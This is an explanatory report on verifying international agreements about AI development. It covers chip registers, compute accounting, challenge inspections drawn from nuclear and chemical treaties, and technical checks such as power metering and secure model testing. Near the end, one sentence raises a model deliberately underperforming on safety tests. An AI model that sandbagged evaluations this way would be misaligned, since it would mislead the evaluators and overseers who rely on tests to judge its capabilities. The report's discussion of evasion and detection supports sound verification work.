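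B might claim that the 12,000 chips burned out and somebody threw them away without telling the registry. The treaty should therefore require owners to hand over failed chips, or at least to destroy them in front of a witness. The glossary lists other ways to cheat the IAEA that would work with chips, such as borrowing items from another site for the day of the inspection and replacing missing ones with dummies. Sealing server racks and counting at several sites on the same day would help.

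*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Hidden buildings may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. Inspectors could take an initial count from owners' reports and site visits, monitor the factories that make new chips, and use cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. Most of this needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

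A party would also declare each site, preferably when it decides to build, as the IAEA now requires for nuclear plants. For a large training run, it would declare the chips, the dates and the planned amount of compute. Operators would need to account for the rest of their chips' time, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a record of its jobs and shows that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden run.

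Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a site has 50,000 of the chips from the earlier examples, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that rate. Over 90 days they provide 4.5 million chip-days, and a run at the limit would take about 2.9 million. The site can rule out a breach by showing that 1.6 million chip-days, or 36% of the total, went to other work. But if the state has ten such sites and can link them, it has to account for 94% of their combined time, because checking each site separately could miss a run that used a little of each.

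Outside records would help test these declarations. The IAEA already matches each shipment of nuclear material with its receipt, and an AI inspectorate could do the same with chip makers' sales. If a maker reports selling 10,000 chips to a company in country B and the company registers only 9,000, someone has to account for the other 1,000.

Electricity use is a rougher check. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that declares 20,000 chips should draw about 30 megawatts. If it draws 45, it could have 10,000 undeclared chips, or the same power line could also supply a factory. Building permits and orders for transformers and cooling equipment can point to a site before any chips arrive. Iraq's suppliers knew about parts of its weapons programme that its declarations left out, and an AI treaty could require exporting states to share such information.

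### How large a hidden site matters

A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 1.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> chip-seconds on the same chips. Dividing that figure by the number of chips gives the length of the run in seconds.

| Chips | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 289 days | 29 days |
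| 1,000 | 40 years | 8 years | 289 days |

With a limit of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a secret site of 1,000 chips is hardly worth looking for. A site of 10,000 chips is a concern only if the cheating party is willing to wait four years to reach the limit, and by then its rivals will probably be ahead. Reaching it within a year would take about 40,000 chips drawing around 60 megawatts, and a site that size is fairly hard to hide. With a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though, 1,000 chips could reach it within a year.

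The nuclear "significant quantity" is a weight, but the AI equivalent has to combine chips and time. Four kilograms of missing plutonium stays four kilograms, while missing chips add computation every day they run, so inspectors cannot ignore a small discrepancy indefinitely. The 40,000 chips also need not be in one place. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of around 5,000 chips might combine for a large run, in which case eight sites would be enough. Inspectors should therefore track a state's total stock of undeclared chips.

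Newer hardware changes these numbers quickly. If a new chip is four times as fast, 10,000 of them can complete the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> run in a year. A register should therefore record computing speed as well as the number of chips. The IAEA makes a similar correction with its "effective kilogram", which gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. Negotiators would also have to agree on how to measure speed, because a chip does more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers.

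The gains in training efficiency described earlier also allow a smaller site to train the same model. If efficiency triples each year, a model that once took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train would take about 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later, and about 1,100 of the faster chips could train it in a year. If the parties had lowered the limit to match, inspectors would have to look for sites small enough to fit in an ordinary warehouse.

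### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Companies, universities and governments already own many AI chips that are not on any international register. Factory monitoring can cover new chips, but the treaty body would have to count existing ones from each owner's first declaration and from sales records of uneven quality. If State B has 3 million chips and its first declaration omits 1% of them, the 30,000 undeclared chips could complete the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> run in about 16 months.

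The IAEA had to check whether a declaration was complete when South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and had to account for material it had produced in secret. South Africa cooperated, and the agency used the case to learn how to do such checks, but a government hiding chips would not cooperate. The problem eases a little over time, because old chips fail and fall behind new ones, so a hidden stock loses value unless its owner can keep adding to it.

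Models are harder to control than chips because anyone with access to the weights can copy them. Diverted plutonium leaves a shortfall in the account, and inspectors may still find the metal, but copying a model removes nothing from the original data centre. If a state completes a forbidden training run and sends the weights to another country, seizing its chips will not undo the breach. Inspectors would need to detect the run from the accounts before it ended, or the treaty would need separate rules to stop weights from leaving the data centre.

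Because the same chips can train models or serve customers, an operator could switch them to a forbidden training run without breaking a seal or changing the count. Running finished models takes so much compute that the operator could often plausibly claim to be doing only that. Scher and Thiergart think power use alone would be a poor way to distinguish training from running models when a well-resourced state is trying to hide what it is doing. They suggest adding other measures, such as temporary access to the code or limits on how fast data can move between groups of chips.

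Some treaties might also need to restrict how models are run. A state could train a model within the limit and then run a million copies of it on military research, without breaking a rule that applied only to training. The register would still help by putting an upper bound on how many copies the state could run on its declared chips. But the parties would have to declare far more about daily operations, and Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult to verify because inspectors would have to know everywhere a model was running.

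## How on-site inspection works

A declaration can state how many chips a data centre holds, but inspectors have to visit to check the number and see what the chips are doing. States have written inspection rights into arms control treaties since 1959, with mixed results. American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, but no government has used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) to demand an inspection of a suspected site. Inspectors under an AI treaty would face an extra difficulty, because the computers they examined would also hold the host's most valuable secrets.

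### Routine, special and challenge inspections

In a routine inspection, the secretariat checks a declared site without any suspicion of a violation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and that the OPCW has around 100 inspectors. Most industrial sites declared under the CWC are eligible for inspection, according to the UK energy ministry's guidance for British companies (DESNZ, 2016).

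A secretariat that has its own doubts can ask for a special inspection, as the IAEA can, while a challenge inspection starts with another government's doubts. A challenge inspection can take place at an undeclared site, so it could reach a hidden data centre that routine visits would miss.

### From request to report

Suppose an AI treaty copies the CWC's rules, and State A suspects State B of a forbidden training run in a converted warehouse. A sends its request to the council and the head of the secretariat at the same time, naming the site, the suspected breach and the grounds for concern. The head of the secretariat chooses a team from a list of trained inspectors and leaves out citizens of both countries. A may also send an observer, whom B can refuse to admit. After that, the time limits are those in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article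 IX*:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| B learns which site the inspectors want to see | At least 12 hours before they arrive in the country |
| B starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| B takes them to the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
| B lets them in, even if the two sides have argued over the site's boundary | 108 hours after they arrive |
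| The inspectors finish | After 84 hours, unless B agrees to more |
| They file a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to headquarters |
| They file the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

In the earlier example, the secretariat became suspicious on day 20 of a 90-day run. On this timetable, it could have a preliminary report by about day 35. But if the council then debated for 60 days, it would reach its finding five days after the run ended.

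Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the inspected state can keep inspectors out for five days after it learns where they are going. Chemical residues often survive a hasty clean-up, but a data centre operator could wipe its logs and send the model abroad in an afternoon. CWC inspectors may check lorries leaving the site but not people or their private cars, and a drive holding a model's weights fits in a pocket. Moving 20,000 chips unnoticed would be much harder than deleting or removing data. An AI treaty would therefore need to make the operator preserve its logs and restrict outgoing data as soon as the state is notified of an inspection.

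The council reviews the final report and considers whether B broke the treaty and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. If A abused that right, the council can consider making A pay some of the inspection's cost.

### Stopping an inspection or approving one

The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, it can do so only if a three-quarters majority considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, so if both have seats on the Council, any nine of the other members can keep it from reaching the required 31 votes by abstaining.

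Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, a state that requests an inspection needs approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. The council has 96 hours to decide, and 22 members can block the inspection by abstaining. China had wanted a high threshold, and the negotiators raised it from a simple majority late in the talks.

Under the test ban treaty, an accuser can point to a tremor that every other party can examine. A network of 337 facilities monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive traces. The treaty text from CTBTO (2022), the organisation preparing for the treaty, requires the secretariat to give every party all the data, raw and processed. An AI treaty would have no such network at first, so an accuser that needed 30 votes might have to reveal what its spies or satellites had found.

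The CWC's rule looks better for AI for that reason, and because it is faster, but it also makes harassment easier. A government could request an inspection every few months to look inside a rival's data centres. The treaty could limit this without requiring a vote on every case by giving each party a yearly quota of requests.

### Why nobody has used the right

In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013) calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the Chemical Weapons Convention. He was an OPCW inspector for nearly a decade, but neither he nor any other inspector had seen one take place.

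Countries that suspect a violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention do not always ask for an inspection. The United States has publicly accused other parties of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither asked for one. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain invited experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify the nerve agent but did not demand entry to a site in Russia.

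A government considering a request has several reasons to hold back. It can first ask the Council to obtain an explanation from the accused state, which must reply within 10 days. It may also have to disclose intelligence to justify its choice of site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used its five days to hide evidence, that state gains a clean report. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments do not request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator.

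The right may deter potential cheats just by existing. That is hard to rule out, but the public accusations suggest that governments with suspicions did not think an inspection would help them.

For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers. An unexplained jump in computing activity would start an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. This would remove much of the political difficulty, but somebody would have to decide how large a jump counts. If the trigger were too sensitive, faulty meters and busy shopping days would set off inspections, and host governments would soon complain.

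### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold waste from the separation. Testing the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had.

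In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites and showed its Board the photographs. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

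Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal put off the IAEA's special inspection of the two sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and the inspection never took place. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

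The agency did its part fairly well. It caught a false declaration within a year, and its Board reached a finding less than two months after the request. It also used one member's intelligence in a way the other members could judge for themselves. But the right to request access had little effect without a response to refusal that North Korea feared more than inspection.

### Watching the factory gate

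The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries inspected each other rather than create an international inspectorate. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, then visited the sites to check the lists. Inspectors also watched the other side destroy its missiles, and each country could make a limited number of short-notice visits a year, starting at twenty.

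Thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left through the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The American team was looking for the banned SS-20, but the factory was still allowed to make a longer-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The inspectors X-rayed one agreed section of the missiles, which was enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the whole design.

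Gate monitoring works when the forbidden product is large and has to leave by a known exit. It would suit chip factories, where inspectors could count the finished chips without seeing how the manufacturer makes them. It would be less useful at a data centre, because the operator can send a trained model out over a fibre-optic cable.

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, neither country could send inspectors under the treaty anymore.

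### Who inspects whom

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have built a database of arms control agreements since 1817, described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. An analysis of its 128 agreements by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days searching the data for lessons on AI.

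*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. For each mechanism, it records who carries out the check, whether the agreement is bilateral or multilateral, how much access the inspectors get, and the purpose of the check, such as testing an initial declaration or answering a challenge.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
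|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

Of the 18 multilateral mechanisms in the bottom row, ten use a body that the treaty created and eight use an existing one. Institutions carry out nine of the 13 challenge checks, though they run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. Institutions tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other look more closely at particular items.

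The numbers describe written rules and don't show how often anyone used them. Thirteen challenge provisions are also too few to conclude much from, especially since the best-known one has never led to an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same 99 mechanisms but count 33 treaties instead of 31. They also say that a multilateral treaty protecting national technical means would be new, because every such clause in the data is bilateral, but the test ban treaty, which is not in force, already has one.

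*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores international agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The INF Treaty gets 54, slightly below START I and New START, the two later US–Russian treaties on long-range weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention gets 19. The paper attributes the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand strict checks. Symmetry doesn't explain the score of 49 for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted inspections that the other parties did not.

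The teams draw different lessons for AI. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, and build towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would create the inspectorate as part of the treaty. Their inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when the monitoring showed something that looked wrong. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and agreed triggers to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems or training data, which they consider harder to carry out and to justify.

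The data provide the weakest support for government oversight of laboratories, because the mechanisms involve states checking other states. For a treaty between only the United States and China, they provide more support for an arrangement like the INF Treaty's, with American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres. The case for a common inspectorate would be stronger in a treaty with many parties.

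### Managed access at a data centre

Under managed access, the host may shield secrets irrelevant to the treaty if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concern. Under the CWC, a host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to the substances that matter. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Inspectors must record in the final report how much access they got, so that the council can tell whether the host obstructed the inspection.

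Some of these rules would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection. Covering the computers at a chemical plant protects the company's business records and leaves the tanks in view. At a data centre, the computers are what the inspectors came to see. Negotiators would have to write new rules about what the host must show, perhaps along these lines:

| What inspectors need to know | What they could learn by accident | A possible restriction |
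|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, and of what type | The capacity set aside for military work | Inspectors choose racks at random, and the host covers the rest |
| Whether the chips could work together on a large run | The company's network design | They trace selected cables and take no photographs |
| What jobs used the chips' time | Customers' names and the timing of experiments | The host replaces names with codes, and inspectors pick some jobs to examine further |
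| Whether a large job was training or serving customers | Model weights, algorithms and customer data | The host's staff run an agreed test while inspectors watch |

Inspectors rarely need to read the model weights, which a thief would most want to steal. Job records are harder to handle because they contain the evidence of a breach, and a company could falsify them before replacing the names in them. Remote and cryptographic checks might eventually let inspectors confirm the records without exposing their contents.

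Inspection conflicts more sharply with secrecy when the work is military. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect national security but not use that right to conceal a breach. If State B seals a hall of 20,000 chips and calls it a defence laboratory, inspectors can measure its power use from outside and ask B to demonstrate that the chips are too poorly connected for a large training run. If B also refuses that request, the inspectors can only report the refusal.

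The host government also needs the legal authority to let inspectors in, because most large data centres are private property. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches. An AI treaty should therefore require each party to pass a law that gives inspectors entry to company sites. Otherwise, a dispute over access may start in a local court while the training run continues.

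### Who could do the job

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that an IAEA or OPCW inspector earns roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also warn that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment drives out experienced staff. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would send people back to the industry after they had inspected several competing companies.

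The rule that excludes citizens of the accusing and accused states would make recruitment harder still. If the United States challenged China, or China challenged the United States, the rule would exclude many of the people who have worked on the largest training runs. Engineers from Britain, France or Japan could replace them, but China might regard these engineers as American allies.

Data centre technicians and electrical engineers can do much of the inspection work, such as counting chips, following cables and checking power meters. A small group of machine-learning experts could design the tests and join a team when it needs to find out what a particular computing job was doing. The treaty body would have to pay these experts well above its normal scale and bar them from joining an inspected company for some time after they leave.

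### How many sites to visit

Inspectors would not have time to visit every declared data centre, so they might choose some at random. Suppose there are 200 sites, four are in breach, and the inspectors visit 40. The chance of missing all four is (160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197), or about 41%, so the inspectors have about a 59% chance of visiting at least one.

Reaching a site does not guarantee that they find the breach. The chance of detection changes a great deal with what the inspectors can see and where they choose to go:

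| Inspection plan | Chance of finding at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 40 random sites, and a visit always reveals a breach | 59% |
| 40 random sites, and a visit reveals a breach 70% of the time | 45% |
| The same, but evidence is visible only during a run lasting a quarter of the year | 13% |
| 40 of the 50 most suspicious sites, which include all four in breach, with a 70% chance at each visit | 96% |

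The third case assumes that each visit falls at a random time in the year and that the operator destroys the evidence when the run ends. Requiring operators to preserve their logs would bring the chance back towards 45%. The last case shows why continuous monitoring and inspection work best together, since even a rough suspicion that narrows 200 sites to 50 helps more than doubling the number of random visits. All four plans would miss a data centre that nobody had declared or suspected.

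### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union left underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty after failing to agree on how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States had wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures.

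*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. If 70 tremors a year had looked suspicious (an invented figure), three random inspections would have had a 4% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven would have had a 10% chance. Either number would have provided little reassurance unless other evidence had pointed the inspectors to the right tremor.

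Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects the same kind of dispute over AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size and let a joint secretariat monitor it. To check a declaration, the monitors would want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. But those facts would also show how quickly a country could assemble computing power and which sites did military work.

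His main argument is that attempts to solve one problem can make another worse. A host that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. This leaves doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the other country use to demand more access, and the demand increases the host's fear of spying. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban could exploit uncertainty in a similar way. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens the tremor, and opponents could assume that a cheat would manage this easily, although it was uncertain how practical it would be.

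Daley agrees with optimists that satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis let states check more while intruding less, but says the optimists overlook what the collected data could reveal. Regular reports of chip use could expose the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Some of those secrets would lose their value within a year or two as methods changed, but a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better tools.

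The INF Treaty is probably the best evidence that this cycle is not inevitable. Two hostile governments let each other's inspectors live beside their missile factories, and they found a test that distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones. Daley counters that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that neither could escape the other's weapons. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to warn its rival.

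The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, is more sceptical. It argues that arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, talent and energy. This is a serious objection to a treaty that tries to cap a country's overall AI capability, but it has less force against Daley's proposal, which would require notice of unusually large training runs and allow development to continue.

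Daley thinks good design can slow the cycle but not end it. He wants monitoring systems that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a run complied, with records that let the host check what the monitors collected and kept. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on how to test claims that somebody could evade the system. Opponents would then have to show that an evasion was practical before using it to demand more access.

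The tests could begin before a treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test ban's monitoring system. Daley says AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. From these, negotiators could at least learn how large a secret run would have to be for inspectors to find it, and how much inspectors would learn about the host while looking.

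## Technical checks on chips and data centres

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but cannot see what they are computing. Technical checks would help the inspector find out, preferably without revealing the host's models or code. Some simple checks, such as limits on the cables between groups of chips, need little or no new technology. The checks that best protect the host's secrets mostly need one to five more years of work, and few have been seriously tested.

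A treaty body might need to check four claims: that chips are where their owners say they are, that nobody is using them for an undeclared large training run, that the model in use is the one that passed its safety tests, and that somebody ran those tests.

### Where the chips are

Remote checks could help keep a chip register accurate with fewer visits. The treaty body would place servers at known points around the world. A server sends a random number to a chip, the chip signs it with a private key (a secret number stored inside the chip), and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. Several servers can narrow the location to a region,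 but not to a building.

The method fails if someone copies the private key, because another device could then respond in the chip's place. Some Nvidia chips already have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys would be secure against a government that has physical access to the chip. They expect better-secured chips to take at least two years. Engineers could instead seal an existing chip and a small security processor in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. That might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

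### Whether the chips did a large training run

Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results across the whole data centre, while a few dozen chips are enough to run a model for customers. Inspectors could therefore have the host divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups.

Capping the data rate between groups of chips can make large training runs impractically slow while leaving enough capacity to serve customers. In the usual method, groups training a model with a trillion weights must share a correction to every weight after each step, which is about 2 terabytes of data. Over a link capped at 100 megabits a second, this takes 44 hours, and a large run has thousands of steps. A group that generates 100,000 fragments of text a second for customers, at 4 bytes each, uses about 3% of the same link.

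Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. A single group of the chips from the earlier examples, working alone for 90 days, could perform about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so the method suits a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> but not one of 10<sup>23</sup>. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the best options if governments need verification soon. They also warn that developers are learning to train with less communication, and that a strict cap could block permitted services that handle images or video.

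Inspectors could also record traffic instead of restricting it. A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable, and a trusted computer could later compare a random sample of that data with the jobs the host declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic this way.

Chips could keep their own records too. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, identifying the code, data and resulting model. Inspectors would check the signatures and add up the jobs to see whether they account for all of the chip's time. No other method gives such a detailed view, but it relies on records made by the chip being inspected. Baker and colleagues think current security features are unlikely to be robust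 enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this type.

Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the treaty body regularly renewed their licences. Chips in a secret data centre would then stop working too. But whoever issued the licences could switch off a country's AI, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

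### Re-running samples of the work

To show that a declared training run happened, the host hands over the code, data, settings and copies of the model saved during training. A trusted cluster of computers starts from one saved copy, repeats the calculations up to the next and compares its result with that copy. Machines round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison must allow for small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers of AI companies. This version first compares hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, and then compares the numbers themselves.

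The trusted cluster needs to re-run only a sample of the segments in a record. If 1% of the segments are false, re-running 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For a run of 10,000 segments, that takes 3% of the original computing. A host might still fabricate records that pass this test, so Baker and colleagues would also test the code and data.

The inspectors would supply and secure the cluster's computers so that the host cannot change the answer. The host would control the room and whatever leaves it, so that the inspectors take away only a short result, such as "match" or "no match".

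Even a perfect match does not show that the chips did nothing else. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on paper may take 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A cheating host could pass off other work as this repetition. Inspectors would therefore have to estimate how efficiently the declared job could have run and compare that with the time and electricity it used.

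### Power meters

Scher and Thiergart doubted power readings in 2024 because a state could probably disguise training as inference by making the training perhaps 20% slower. Temporary access to the code would let inspectors set a baseline by watching the host run an approved job and recording its power use. After that, they would need only the meter, and would ask to see the code again if the readings drifted from the baseline.

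Kimpson, Baker and Graham are more optimistic about using a power meter on its own in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In most large training runs, the chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so the power use of the whole building has a rhythm. Their method follows that rhythm even when its speed drifts. On simulated data, with at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of the training runs that an operator had declared as inference but made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

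Only one of the eight ways of hiding a training run worked in tests. At its strongest, it concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, an operator hiding a run also needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. If that held for large models, a 90-day run on the same chips would take between 174 and 330 days, which would give even a slow council time to act.

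These results make power metering look much better than it did in 2024. But they come from a simulation, which covers only what its designers included. Real data centres have faulty meters, mixed workloads and operators who can invent methods beyond the eight tested.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A secure part of the chip can calculate and sign a hash of a model's weights and code during the safety test, and again when the model is serving customers. If the hashes match, the two models are identical, and neither side has had to show the other the weights.

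Even the smallest change to a model's weights produces a different hash, and companies often update their models after testing. The treaty would have to require either a new test after each update or a tamper-resistant record of changes that shows how much the model differs from the tested version.

Confidential computing, another security feature in some AI chips, could also protect the test. The host supplies its model and the inspectors supply their test questions, both encrypted. Both sides have already read the program that will run the model on the questions, and the chip runs only that program. The output can be as short as "pass" or "fail", signed to show where it came from. This keeps the host's weights secret from the inspectors, and also hides the questions so that nobody can train a model to pass the test.

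The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but its participants were willing partners, and a treaty would have to work between rivals. In late 2024, Nvidia's version of the feature worked on only one chip at a time, while the largest models need many.

Even a secure test can underestimate what a model can do. Developers might deliberately make the model underperform, the model might do so itself, or evaluators may not know how to draw out all its capabilities. Scher and Thiergart regard this as a long-term scientific problem, and protecting the test as a narrower engineering task.

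### Finding what nobody declared

Like routine visits, most of these methods cover only chips the treaty body already monitors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this is a particular problem if the treaty restricts research done with finished models, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

People may be the best source of information about secret sites. A treaty could protect whistleblowers with promises of asylum and give them a reporting channel that their government cannot monitor. Inspectors could also interview engineers in a neutral country, with guarantees for their safety. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. These figures are too high, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. Intelligence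 agencies can add evidence from intercepted messages and informants.

Each method asks the two sides to trust different things:

| Method | What inspectors must trust | What the host must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Timing replies from chips | The private keys and the servers | That the system learns only the location |
| Limiting links | That cameras and visits would reveal an extra cable | That inspectors will not misuse the network layout |
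| Network taps | That the taps cover every relevant cable | That the taps contain no spying device |
| Signed chip records | The chip's designer and manufacturer | That the records do not expose the code |
| Re-running samples | That the host cannot fake the saved copies | That only the result leaves the cluster |
| Secure testing | That the chip runs the agreed program | That the tests cannot extract the weights |
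| Whistleblowers and interviews | That the source is honest and well informed | That staff reveal only breaches |

### Three ways to organise the methods

Scher and Thiergart start with policy goals. They ask how a verifier could locate chips, show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that a model evaluation is authentic, then rate the methods for each goal. This suits negotiators who have a draft clause and want to know whether anyone could check it. Their most useful finding is that access can replace technology, because inspectors who may read the code do not need a device that classifies a job without reading it.

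Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers rely on technology (security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people. Each is meant to be able to check a whole agreement by itself, so that another remains if one fails. They also split the work into four tasks: checking that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. A cheat will exploit whichever task the verifiers do worst, so a treaty body that perfected the first three but neglected hidden data centres would achieve little.

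Multiple layers of verification add less protection if one trick defeats several of them. If six independent layers each missed half of all breaches, only 1.6% of breaches would escape all six. If hiding a data centre defeated all three technical layers, the three that depend on people would together miss 12.5% of such breaches.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by American, Chinese and other authors, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, re-running and signed records under proof, and limits on links under infrastructure, though a signed record also depends on the chip that produces it. The paper covers how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and looks for arrangements both countries could accept.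 It is cautious about readiness and calls for more research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry.

Baker and colleagues' version is probably the best for helping a treaty designer find gaps, because they ask what would happen if a method failed. Shih and colleagues put more weight on whether the two governments would trust the tools at all. A lack of trust could stop a technically sound method from being used.

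### Development times, costs and pilots

Scher and Thiergart gave these ratings in November 2024:

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre exits | High | Under 2 years |
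| Comparing power use with a baseline | High | Under 2 years |
| Timing replies from chips | High | 2–4 years |
| Confirming that the tested and deployed models match | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running samples of work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Security processors attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Cost estimates are harder to find. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped nearly that many data centre chips in 2023 alone, and its sales have grown rapidly since. The high cost of replacement is a strong argument for taps, meters and other devices that operators can add to the chips they already own.

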